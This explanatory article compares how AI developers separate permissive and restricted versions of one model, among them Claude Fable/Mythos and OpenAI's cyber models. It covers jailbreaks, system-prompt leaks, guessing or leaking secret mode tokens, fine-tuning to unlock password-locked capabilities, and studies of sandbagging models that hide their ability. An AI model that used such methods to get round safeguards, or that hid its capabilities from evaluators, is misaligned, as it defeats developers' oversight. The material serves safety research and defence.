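# Permissive and restricted versions of one AI model: how easily a user can get from one to the other

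## What does it mean to ship a permissive and a restricted version of one model?

A large language model is a program that replies to text with text. Several AI companies now offer one model in two or more versions that differ mainly in which requests they answer. Ordinary users get the restricted version, which refuses, blocks or reroutes some requests, most often about hacking or about biology that could be used in weapons. Approved users can get a permissive version, which answers more of those requests. For example, penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report the holes, need help that an AI developer would not want to give to criminals.

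The versions all run on the same trained network, or the same part of one, called the backbone. The restricted version may therefore still be capable of much of what the permissive one can do. How easily a user can get from one to the other depends first on what separates them, and developers have separated them in quite different ways.

### Weights, activations and prompts

Weights are the numbers that determine what a model does, and a large model has billions of them. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Anyone with the weight files and suitable hardware can run the model and alter it, so most leading companies keep the files on their own servers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

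Activations are the numbers that the network computes as it turns an input into an answer. Each layer produces long lists of them and passes them to the next layer. A new question produces new activations but does not change the weights.

Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text (pretraining). Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's weights by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, usually for a small fraction of the cost of pretraining.

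Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline certain requests. The developer collects harmful requests and rewards the model for refusing them, until it also refuses similar requests it was not trained on. This procedure is not designed to erase what the model learned in pretraining. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the safety report that accompanied the release, mentions a "helpful-only" version that exists during training and has no safeguards.

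A system prompt is text that the developer, or a business using the model, places before the user's messages, usually where the user can't see it. The model processes it along with the rest of the conversation. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its chat site, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests, in both single exchanges and longer conversations, without any change to its weights.

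### Where the difference between two versions can lie

The simplest way to make two versions is to write two system prompts. These are mode prompts, which tell one model which behaviour to show, so both behaviours are always available in the model. A user would have to supply or imitate the permissive prompt, or get the model to disregard the restrictive one, to reach the permissive behaviour. A jailbreak is any way of prompting a model that gets it to answer requests its safeguards should stop.

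A developer can instead leave the model unchanged and add a safety classifier, a separate model that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The user then gets a refusal or a fallback, which is an answer from a weaker model than the one requested. To get past the classifier, a user needs both the request and the answer to be in a form it doesn't block. Someone who had the original model's weights could run that model without the classifier, because the two are separate programs.

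An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour and can be attached or removed. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A layer that multiplies its input by a large matrix W in the original model multiplies it by W + BA in the adapted one, where B and A are two thin matrices that hold everything the adapter has learned. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, and an adapter of rank 16 adds about 131,000, under one per cent. A developer could attach a permissive adapter for approved customers, or put the refusals into an adapter that everybody else gets. To remove those refusals, a user would have to detach the adapter, swap it for another or train the model further to override it.

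Developers or users can also edit a model's activations while it runs. They add a direction v, called a steering vector, at a chosen layer, which changes the activation h to h + αv, where α sets the strength. A user must control the machine running the model to undo this edit or make their own. Researchers use the term "model tampering" for attacks that change weights or activations, whereas a jailbreak changes only the input.

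The developer may also fine-tune all the weights, which produces a second complete model. To switch to the permissive version, a user of the restricted one must then either obtain the permissive model's weights or train the restricted model enough to shift it toward permissive behavior.

The account is the last of these places, and it is separate from the network. The login determines which prompt, filter or model a customer gets, so a user who wants the permissive version would have to become an approved customer or pose as one. Trusted access programmes, which give vetted people or organisations the permissive version, control access through the account. Commercial products nearly always combine account controls with one of the technical methods.

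### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, are the same underlying model and differ only in filtering. Fable, for general use, has classifiers that cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (querying a model on a large scale to train a competitor). A request that triggers one of them goes to Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model at the time, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions in early data involved no fallback, and that Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in those sessions. Benchmark scores in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair fit this account, with Fable 5 scoring much like Mythos 5 where the classifiers did not trigger and much like Opus 4.8 where they did.

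Mythos is one model with several safeguard configurations. At launch, members of Project Glasswing, a group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, received it with the cyber safeguards off. Anthropic planned another configuration for biomedical researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. Filters make this easy because the company can switch one off for a single customer. With fine-tuning, each combination would need its own model.

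The boundary has also moved since the launch. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September, again with identical weights. Anthropic now let Fable users look for vulnerabilities in source code at every level of access. It also put Mythos 5.1 behind Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests patches, and opened that product to all its enterprise customers. These customers can use the permissive version inside a narrow tool but can't ask it arbitrary questions.

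Anthropic's 5.1 card describes Mythos as having no safeguards in one passage and more permissive ones in another. The second description is better, because Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, as one would expect if refusal training shaped the weights the two versions share. A Fable user who got past every filter would therefore reach Mythos, which still refuses some requests, and not the helpful-only model.

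Version 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, keeps the design. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that strong safeguards allow it to offer Fable to everyone, and it invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so customers pay no more for the permissive version, though they need approval to use it. The commentator Mowshowitz, who goes through each of these system cards, likewise found in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the safeguards were the only difference.

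### OpenAI's cyber models

OpenAI makes a permissive version by changing the model's weights. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, April 2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse less often in legitimate security work. The fine-tuning also added some abilities, such as analysing compiled software without its source code. At first, only vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers could use the model.

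With the next model the scheme had three levels, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with a request for a working demonstration of a published software flaw. Under default access, a filter stops the conversation, or the model itself declines and offers defensive help. A vetted defender using the same GPT-5.5 with looser filters gets the demonstration. If the defender then asks to try it on a live server, GPT-5.5 declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, the fine-tuned version, complies.

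How much of the gap is filter and how much is training? OpenAI has measured this, at least for the hardest requests. By August it had renamed the levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general model, then GPT-5.6 Sol, without the system-level filters. Daybreak Red gives them the retrained GPT-5.6-Cyber. For OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) the company counted how often each would respond to requests about chaining exploits, bypassing authentication and similar work:

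| Version | Filters | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general release | on | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | off | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous permissive model | Red tier | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Red tier | 95.0% |

Removing the filters gained half a percentage point, and retraining gained 93. The first figure is small in part because OpenAI designed the test around requests that its general model tends to refuse. The filters do get in the way of everyday defensive work, which is why Daybreak Blue exists. But the two companies have put the barrier in different places. A jailbreak that only got past the filter would give a Fable user the equivalent of Mythos, but would do almost nothing for a GPT-5.6 Sol user with an advanced request.

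OpenAI's current offering is based on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. The general release does not make all of Astra's cyber capabilities equally accessible, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Some defenders have early access to Astra through Daybreak Blue. On 5 November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that it trained for authorised vulnerability research. Shao reported that only a small number of approved customers would have it at first, for fear that it could make attacks much more powerful in the wrong hands (*OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, 2026). These customers belong to Daybreak Red, and by default their requests to OpenAI's API must come from approved networks (Riley, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, 2026).

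GPT-6 Cyber is stricter than its predecessor in one respect. OpenAI trained it to keep to the targets a researcher has authorised, and tested this by surrounding a hard assignment with easy but forbidden targets. Riley reports that, with no safety instructions in place, the model strayed in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. "Permissive" describes the range of requests a model will take on, and a developer can widen that range while making the model stricter in other ways.

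Other developers also vary access by user. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first, and Anthropic rebuilt its cyber programme around three tiers in October.

### Suppressed and absent capability

A capability is suppressed if the model's weights still support it but that version is trained or set up not to use it. It is absent if the weights don't support it, because the model never learned it or truly lost it. The two can look the same in a chat window, since the user gets no useful answer either way.

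Getting from the restricted version to the permissive one is much easier when a capability is suppressed than when it is absent. If it is suppressed, the model still has the knowledge, and the attacker only has to change whether it answers. If it is absent, the attacker has to add the knowledge, which means finding training data, paying for computation and knowing enough of the subject to judge the result. A prompt can supply the missing knowledge only if the attacker already has it, for example in a textbook. Most attacks on restricted versions are therefore worth trying only if the capability is suppressed.

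Fable has the same weights as Mythos, so those weights contain every capability Mythos has. However, when a classifier routes a request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model produces the answer. A user who persuades Opus to comply gets only what Opus can do, and would still have to get past the classifier to reach the Mythos capability.

For OpenAI's pairs, the evidence is indirect but mostly supports the same conclusion. OpenAI said it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber primarily to be more permissive, and did not intend it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. The August results are stronger evidence. On ExploitBench, a test of turning a known browser flaw into a full attack, GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber in the standard setting, even though the same Sol completed only 2.0% of the advanced requests. The most likely explanation is that Sol already had the skill and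 the benchmark does not trigger its refusals.

The permissive version can, however, have some abilities that the restricted one lacks. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym, an easier test of the same kind, and on some specialised tasks OpenAI had trained it for. For the GPT-6 pair, OpenAI says the cyber model beats Astra on most cyber tasks, while the outside laboratory Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long multistep tasks, where GPT-6 Cyber was stronger. So a user who removed every refusal from Astra would get most of GPT-6 Cyber's abilities but would miss some of what the extra training added.

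No quick test can show that a model lacks a capability, because a model that fails under one kind of prompting may succeed under another. How quickly the model gains the capability through fine-tuning is better evidence. If a little fine-tuning is enough, particularly on examples that do not teach the subject, the capability was already in the weights. If the model learns it about as slowly as a model that never had it, the capability was absent or nearly so.

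### The case for one backbone and the case for separate models

Companies share a backbone between the two versions partly to save money. Pretraining takes most of the computing budget, and a separate frontier model for the general public would need a second run. Companies also want ordinary customers to have their best model. Anthropic wanted to give all users Mythos-level capability once it had safeguards it trusted, and argued that a fallback answer from Opus is far better for the customer than a refusal. Some safety testing also carries over when the versions share weights. Anthropic ran its alignment assessment on Mythos 5 and expected a similar result for Fable 5 because the underlying model was the same.

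Security professionals complain that a model made safe for everyone keeps refusing their requests. OpenAI retrained GPT-5.6-Cyber partly because researchers had met persistent refusals from the previous version. In its April announcement, OpenAI argued more broadly that cyber skills serve both attack and defence, so the risk depends on the user as well as the model. If that is right, it makes sense to build the skill once and check people before giving them access to it.

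People who prefer separate models argue that a single successful bypass of the safeguards can give a user access to whatever is in the weights. Anthropic itself thinks it is probably impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole class of harmful requests as if the safeguards were absent. From April to June 2026, the company acted accordingly and gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of defenders. Everybody else used less capable models, which no prompt could have made as capable as Mythos.

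Filters also make a model less useful to honest users. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) interprets Anthropic's benchmark table as showing that Fable 5.1 lost 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cyber safeguards fired on tasks with no cyber content. A general model that had never learned the dangerous material would not need such broad filters.

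A model can acquire dangerous capabilities without being deliberately trained for them. Anthropic asked its models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies and potentially in designing harmful viruses. The Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models, even though Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The overlap is clearer in cybersecurity, because someone who understands code well enough to repair it has much of the knowledge needed to break it. A separate public model may therefore have to be less capable in general, as Opus was compared with Mythos. The main disagreement is over whether developers can remove the dangerous capabilities and leave the rest intact, which is an empirical question.

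### Levels of access and measures of cost

Anthropic's stated aim for Fable is to make any remaining jailbreak so slow and costly that the company can catch it before anyone uses it at scale. Testing that aim requires finding out who could jailbreak the model and how much time and money they would need, as well as whether it can be done at all. The first step is to establish how much of the system the user can access.

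| Level of access | What the user can do | What lies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Type messages and read answers | The user's side of the prompt, and the wording that a filter sees |
| API with settings or fine-tuning | Send requests from a program, usually write the system prompt, sometimes train the model on chosen examples | The whole prompt, and the weights indirectly, through the developer's own training service |
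| One set of weights | Run and change the restricted version on a machine of one's own | Adapters, activations and all the weights; outside filters and account checks no longer apply |
| Both sets of weights | Compare the restricted and permissive versions number by number | The exact difference between them, as well as everything above |

An API (application programming interface) lets other software use a model. Anthropic and OpenAI do not let customers download the models described here, so their users have only chat or API access unless somebody steals the files. Experiments with weights are done mostly on open-weight models. For Fable and Mythos, the last two rows of the table would be the same, since anyone who had either set of weights would have both.

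The difficulty of getting from one version to the other can be measured by the access, skill, time and money it takes. The skill required ranges from copying a prompt off a website to writing training code. The time includes failed attempts, which matter more on a company's servers than on a private machine because each failure there may alert the developer. The money pays for queries, rented hardware and training data.

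The fifth measure, loss of model quality, is easy to overlook. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the attacked model answers. But an answer can be fluent and wrong, and some attacks damage the model. Researchers should therefore compare the attacked model with the permissive version itself. GPT-5.6-Cyber completes 95.0% of OpenAI's advanced requests. An attack that made GPT-5.6 Sol answer 95% of them would match that rate, but the attacked model would be equivalent to the permissive version only if its exploits also worked about as often.

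## Can a user switch modes by finding the right prompt?

If only a mode prompt separates the two versions, a user with just a chat window may be able to switch between them. The user would need to find the text that triggers the permissive behaviour, or something that works as well, and get it into the part of the input where the model responds to it.

### How training ties a behaviour to a piece of text

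Fine-tuning takes a prompt x and an example answer y, and adjusts the weights so that y becomes more probable after x. To get two behaviours out of one model, a developer includes the same prompt twice, each time with a different marker m in front and a different answer behind. The training then minimises

L = −Σ log p(y | m, x)

over all the examples. The two copies of the question are identical, so the model can predict both answers well only if it uses the marker.

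Si, Sun and colleagues at Qiyuan Tech in Beijing did this with three behaviours in *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025). They started from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and collected about 11,000 English prompts from a safety dataset. They had Qwen3-8B itself write three answers to each prompt: a constructive one that follows the safety policy and steers the user towards something useful, an unfiltered one that ignores the policy, and a plain refusal. The unfiltered answers are for red-teaming, in which a developer's own staff attack a model to find its weak points. Since Qwen3-8B wrote these answers too, the training added no new harmful knowledge but taught the model when to use what it already had.

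The researchers then assigned each behaviour a "magic token", a random string of eight lower-case letters and digits. They put the matching string in the system prompt of each training example, added ordinary conversations to keep the model fluent, and ran standard fine-tuning on eight GPUs. Once the model is deployed, the operator's server adds the string to the system prompt, and the user never sees it. A moderation system could, for instance, insert the string for refusal whenever it flags a request.

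The switch works fairly well. Averaged over five English test sets, the company's own classifier sorted the answers like this:

| String in the system prompt | Constructive answers | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive | 95.8% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| Unfiltered | 31.8% | 67.8% | 0.4% |
| Refusing | 11.4% | 0.0% | 88.6% |

The unfiltered mode looks safer in the table than it is, because one of the test sets consists mostly of harmless questions. On the harmful questions in that set, 71% of the mode's answers were unsafe.

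Having an unfiltered mode also did not visibly worsen the constructive one. Si and colleagues score an answer 2 if it is safe and useful, 1 if it is a refusal and 0 if it is unsafe, then rescale the total to a maximum of 100. The constructive mode averaged 97.55 in English, compared with 78.29 for the original Qwen3-8B and 97.58 for a version they trained only to be safe, in two stages.

In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a similar key for a narrower purpose. Their model answers general questions for everybody, but answers questions in one protected field, such as medicine, only if the system prompt contains a key of ten random tokens. They trained it on pairs of answers to prefer the detailed answer with the key and the refusal without it. The version built on Llama 3 8B made the right choice 99.8% of the time in the medical test.

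One of their experiments shows that such a lock suppresses knowledge without removing it. They taught the models facts about invented authors, which the models could not have seen in earlier training, and then locked some of those facts behind the key. With the key, the Llama 3 model scored 0.976 for recalling the locked facts, compared with 0.983 for a model without the lock. Without the key, it refused to answer.

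### Guessing the string

Each of the eight characters in a magic token can be any of 26 letters or 10 digits, so there are 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, possible strings. A guesser would have to try about half of them on average. This would take about 45 years at a thousand guesses a second and cost about $141 million at a hundredth of a cent per guess, and the provider would presumably notice so many attempts. SudoLM's key is longer, and Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ keys of ten tokens.

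This arithmetic assumes that only the exact string works, as with an email password. A login server compares two strings and rejects the attempt if they differ by even one character. A neural network instead computes a response to whatever text it gets, so it could in principle respond to a slightly different string as it would to the correct one.

Liu and colleagues conclude that SudoLM requires an exact match to its key. But they tried ten random keys at each of three lengths, and a random key is almost certain to be nothing like the real one. Their test therefore doesn't show whether a nearly correct key would work.

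Si and colleagues also tried random strings on a version of their model trained in both English and Chinese. They report that a wrong string leaves the model in a safe mode. This is roughly right, since none of these tests put the model in the unfiltered mode, but its scores did fall. The English average was 97.45 with the constructive string and 90.83 with a random one, and on jailbreak prompts the score fell from 94.30 to 83.35. Leaving out the system prompt lowered the English average less, to 93.97. Because a refusal earns half marks, these scores do not show how much of the fall came from unsafe answers and how much from extra refusals.

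### Leaked prompts

A leak is a bigger risk than guessing. The string is part of the text that the model processes, so a user may be able to get the model to repeat it. In February 2023 a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to print its confidential instructions within days of its launch. A similar leak would reveal all eight characters, which could otherwise take 2.8 trillion guesses to find. Once the string was posted on a website, other users could copy it.

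An ordinary user who extracts the system prompt learns only the constructive string, which gives them the mode they already have. The unfiltered string appears in the sessions of people with permissive access, so a leak has to start with one of them or with the developer's own code or logs. Few people have that access if the permissive version is for a few employees, as Si and colleagues intend, but if it is for thousands of approved customers, every one of them can try to extract the string and pass it on.

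The user must then put the string in the right place. In both designs it goes in the system prompt, but a chat user can write only in the user's part of the conversation. Liu and colleagues give an example that suggests this matters, though one example is weak evidence. They trained a variant with the key in the user's instruction, and that model treated the key as a jumble of Spanish, German and Russian and tried to translate it. A customer who uses the model through an API can usually write the system prompt, so placement is no obstacle for them unless the provider makes it one.

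The provider can block a leaked string fairly easily by deleting it from any text that comes from outside. Replacing the string takes more work, because its effect is trained into the weights and a new string requires new training. Liu and colleagues list the fixed key as a limitation of SudoLM and warn that a leak could give outsiders unauthorised control. Instead of a prompt, some other designs use a key that rearranges the weights.

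Neither group tested leaked strings. But the model responds to the string in the same way whoever supplies it, so the results for approved users also apply to a thief who gets it into the system prompt.

Si and colleagues seem to take the same view of their own lock, since they withheld the three-mode model because of its unfiltered mode. They instead released TinyR1-S-8B, which lacks that mode but has an "adhere" mode for general assistance that follows requests more readily. Anyone who downloads the model controls the server and can therefore choose the mode. Across six sets of safety tests, the same weights gave safe answers 96.7% of the time in constructive mode and 62.4% in adhere mode. On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, the figures were 89.6% and 30.0%.

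### Getting the behaviour without the string

A user may be able to bring out the locked behaviour without the string. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) is the classic test of this.

Researchers built password-locked models to have an ability that was certainly present and certainly hidden. They took a fairly capable model, such as a DeepSeek model with seven billion weights, and trained it to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to reproduce the answers of a much weaker model, usually Pythia-1B. Four-fifths of the training prompts for the weak behaviour contained a wrong password, which taught the model to ignore every password except the real one. Without the password, the model gives a worse answer rather than refusing, so someone who did not know about the password would conclude that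 it was a worse model.

The researchers then tried to recover the ability by fine-tuning the model without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as coding or mathematics, repeated training on a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Training in one subject also recovered performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

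Without good examples, training restored the locked model's abilities only partly or not at all. When the researchers trained it on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, it outperformed Llama 7B but stayed below its own full ability, however many answers they used. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's correct attempts, recovered most of the coding ability. It worked poorly in mathematics when the model had learned to imitate Pythia-1B, which solves so few problems that there was hardly anything to reward. In a toy experiment, very small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards.

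This helps an attacker only up to a point. A single correct demonstration is easy to get for a programming exercise, but for a dangerous laboratory procedure the attacker would already need a correct procedure, though the transfer between subjects suggests that a harmless demonstration might sometimes be enough. More importantly, all of these attacks require fine-tuning access. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their models are a poor test of jailbreak prompts, because they didn't try to make the locks resist them. Their results provide very little evidence about what someone can do from a chat window, though they provide a great deal about what the weights contain.

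The models are now old and small, but later work has largely confirmed the finding and added the missing evidence about prompts. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners to test whether sandbagging, or hiding one's true ability, can be detected. The red team locked two copies of Llama 3.3 70B so that they imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and mixed them with three honest models. The blue team had to find the locked ones.

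In the first round, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could do anything except train the models. It tried worked examples and sixteen different system prompts, among other methods, and classified one of the five models correctly. Cedar, a locked model that underperformed on most tasks, gained less from the prompts than some of the honest models. Oak, which underperformed only on hacking challenges, gained eight percentage points on them, and the team correctly flagged it as a likely sandbagger. But the team also flagged all three honest models, so its one success is weak evidence of what prompts can reveal.

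Oak's password was the indentation of the list of available tools, rather than a word. Oak performed well if the list was indented by two spaces and badly if it was indented by four. Greenblatt and colleagues had similarly used the difference between English and Spanish as a password. Training can tie a behaviour to any regular feature of the prompt, and there is no reason to expect a search through plausible sentences to find that feature.

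Training worked where prompts had failed. Training on one correct demonstration of the task brought Cedar up to its full performance and beyond. After the game, the same training raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points, although the password raised it by only 13. Demonstrations from other tasks unlocked Cedar but not Oak, whose lock was narrower, so the easy transfer seen in 2024 does not always happen. Training the models not to refuse had no effect, unsurprisingly, because they had never refused. Taylor and colleagues caution that password locks may be easier to undo than underperformance that arises in other ways.

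A response prefill falls between a prompt and a training run. The researcher writes the beginning of the model's answer, and the model continues from there. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that a prefill recovers part of a locked ability without any demonstrations or training. Whoever runs the model can use a prefill, and some APIs have allowed it, but an ordinary chat window does not.

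*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tests activation editing on eleven password-locked models and reports that it elicits the hidden capabilities as well as fine-tuning does. But the method takes its reference activations from runs that use the password, and a user who has the password can already unlock the model.

Developers can also make a password lock harder to bypass. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes adding a second round of training, called circuit breaking, to the password lock. This training pushes the model's internal states away from their previous directions when the password is absent, and holds them where they were when it is present. The lock then affects the whole internal state, rather than mostly shifting it along a single direction. The reference-grafting paper treats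 such locks as the limit of its method.

### Policies in plain language

A random string selects one of the behaviours the developer has prepared. Some researchers instead let the prompt describe the behaviour, which raises the question of who may write the description.

In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) train a model to follow a "safety config", a plain-English description of what it may and may not produce. A games company's config, for example, could allow bloody fight scenes but forbid severed limbs. The company's safety expert writes the config. The model's provider reviews it, changes it if necessary, and puts it in the system prompt of an interface made for that company. Players and other end users never get direct access to the controllable model. The design depends on this rule, because the model has learned to follow configs it has never seen,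 and anyone who could write a config could write a permissive one.

The model sometimes breaks its config even when nobody is attacking it. On 200 test prompts from five realistic scenarios, human judges rated 77% of its answers as helpful and within the config, and 8% as helpful but in violation of it.

An end user could type a permissive config into the chat. Genuine configs are written in plain English and contain no secret, so the model can reject the user's version only because it appears in the user's message instead of the system prompt. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI introduced a training method for this, the instruction hierarchy, which teaches a model to ignore instructions from a lower-ranked source when they conflict with those from a higher-ranked one. Zhang and colleagues expect this method to protect their configs from users who try to alter them.

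But a model trained to rank the system prompt first can still be bad at following it. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, which they understood to have had this training. They scored each answer for helpfulness and counted the score as negative if the answer broke the config. GPT-4o mini scored 0.281 without the config, 0.251 with it, and 0.222 with the config and five worked examples. That was two years ago, and models have improved a lot since. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt made Mythos 5.1 handle harmful requests better, so a current model does respond to such text. But that finding doesn't establish how often a model keeps following the instructions when a user argues against them.

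The jailbreak tests of the Qiyuan models come closer to answering that question, because they test whether a user's text can override a safe setting. With the constructive string in place, the English magic-token model gave unsafe answers to 3% of the prompts in one jailbreak set, and the bilingual version did so for 7.1% of the prompts in WildJailbreak. These are good results for such small models; the original Qwen3-8B gave unsafe answers to 68.8% of the WildJailbreak prompts. But the prompts were general-purpose, and an attacker who knew about the modes could write prompts that target them.

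An attacker can also keep trying. If a model followed its system prompt in 99.9% of attempts, an attacker who made a thousand independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A commercial provider may have protections that the mode prompt itself doesn't offer. It may notice a thousand attempts and close the account, and it may have a classifier that the attacker must also get past.

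*Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group behind magic tokens, presents PACT, a system meant to limit what a prompt can unlock. PACT is built on the same Qwen3-8B and has two layers of policy. Training puts a global policy into the weights, which covers the most serious risks, including biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A user policy in the prompt covers everything else, and whoever deploys the model can rewrite it. For each type of request, the user policy specifies whether the model should comply, offer a safer alternative or refuse.

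PACT classifies each request before answering. It checks the global policy first, and if the request matches one of the grave risks, it offers a safer alternative or refuses without checking the user policy. A user might write a policy that tells the model to comply with such requests, so the researchers included forbidden settings of that kind in the training data, with refusal as the correct response.

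| Design | What selects the behaviour | Who controls it | What stands in the way of an imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic tokens | A random string | The operator's server | The string is secret |
| SudoLM | A random ten-token key | Approved users, who receive the key | The key is secret |
| Controllable safety alignment | A plain-language config | Approved users write it and the provider reviews it | End users cannot reach the system prompt |
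| PACT | A plain-language policy, below a fixed global one | Whoever deploys the model writes the lower policy | Training to refuse forbidden settings |

PACT is the only one of these designs in which a perfect imitation should gain the user little, at least for the most dangerous requests, because it has no permissive setting for those requests. This also means that a developer who wanted to give a vetted virologist more help with them than the public gets would have to do it some other way.

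The paper calls PACT's global policy non-overridable, which is too strong. With only the global policy in force, PACT gave safe answers to 95.9% of prompts on average across its safety tests, but unsafe answers to 12.4% of WildJailbreak prompts. Si and colleagues list three weaknesses they have not yet addressed: text that makes PACT misclassify a request, conflicts between policies when a request fits several labels, and text that tampers with PACT's reasoning to change which action it chooses. An attacker who got a dangerous request misclassified would not need to imitate a policy, because PACT would not classify the request as one the global policy forbids.

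## How well do filters hold when both versions have the same weights?

Like PACT, every filter fails when it misclassifies a request. Anthropic uses separate systems to classify requests to Claude Fable. The user can't instruct these systems, which should make mistakes rarer. But each mistake matters more, because a wrongly allowed request reaches Mythos.

### From request to answer

Fable's cybersecurity filter has two stages. The first is a probe, a small program that computes a suspicion score from Claude's activations as it processes a conversation. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes w · h + b, where h is the list of activations and w and b are learned in training. This takes almost no compute compared with running the model, so Anthropic can screen all traffic with it. If the probe flags a conversation, the system passes it to a language model trained as a classifier. The system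 then uses the outputs of both the probe and the classifier to decide whether to block.

A probe should be harder to fool by rewording than a text-only filter, because it uses the activations the model computes from the request. However, a probe works only on the model it was trained for. Fable and Opus 4.8 have different activations, so each needs its own probe.

To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges about hacking and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It kept adding attacks from its automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks, in which the model uses software tools over many steps, because it expects large-scale abuse to take that form.

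In most Claude applications, blocked cyber requests now fall back to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the current version. Developers who use the API have to set up the fallback themselves. Another classifier covers work on building frontier AI models. It has used the same kind of fallback since shortly after launch, when Anthropic withdrew a hidden safeguard based on steering.

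The fallback withholds much more of the ability to exploit flaws than of the ability to reproduce known ones. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit for flaws in the Firefox browser in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. When the task was only to reproduce a known flaw from a description, Mythos 5 succeeded 83.8% of the time and Opus 4.8 78.1%.

The filter can take many turns to trigger. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, the filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Fable presumably spent the early turns on preliminaries, since Anthropic reported at launch that the filter kept it from making any progress on such tasks. None of these runs involved an attempt to evade the filter, so they show how sensitive it is but not how well it resists an attack.

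In addition to the classifiers, the model itself refuses some requests, and Anthropic analyses stored conversations for patterns of misuse. For this analysis, it began requiring that business customers' traffic on Mythos-class models be kept for 30 days.

### The safety margin

Defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things, so Anthropic had to decide which requests the filter should stop. In a later post on Fable's safeguards, Anthropic sorted cyber requests into four categories:

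| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better tell who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, block a large fraction |
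| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The blocks in the bottom two rows come largely from what Anthropic calls the safety margin. In the simplest case, a classifier scores each request and blocks those above a threshold. Some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly, and lowering it blocks more of both. Anthropic deliberately made the margin larger for Fable 5 than in any previous launch, so that a request had to look clearly safe to get through.

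The margin also protects against jailbreaks. A trick that makes requests look slightly safer may get a borderline request past the threshold, but a request that is plainly about ransomware needs a much stronger trick. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) therefore distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak: minor ones, which unblock only ambiguous requests or those in the margin; narrow ones, which unblock one harmful behaviour; and universal ones.

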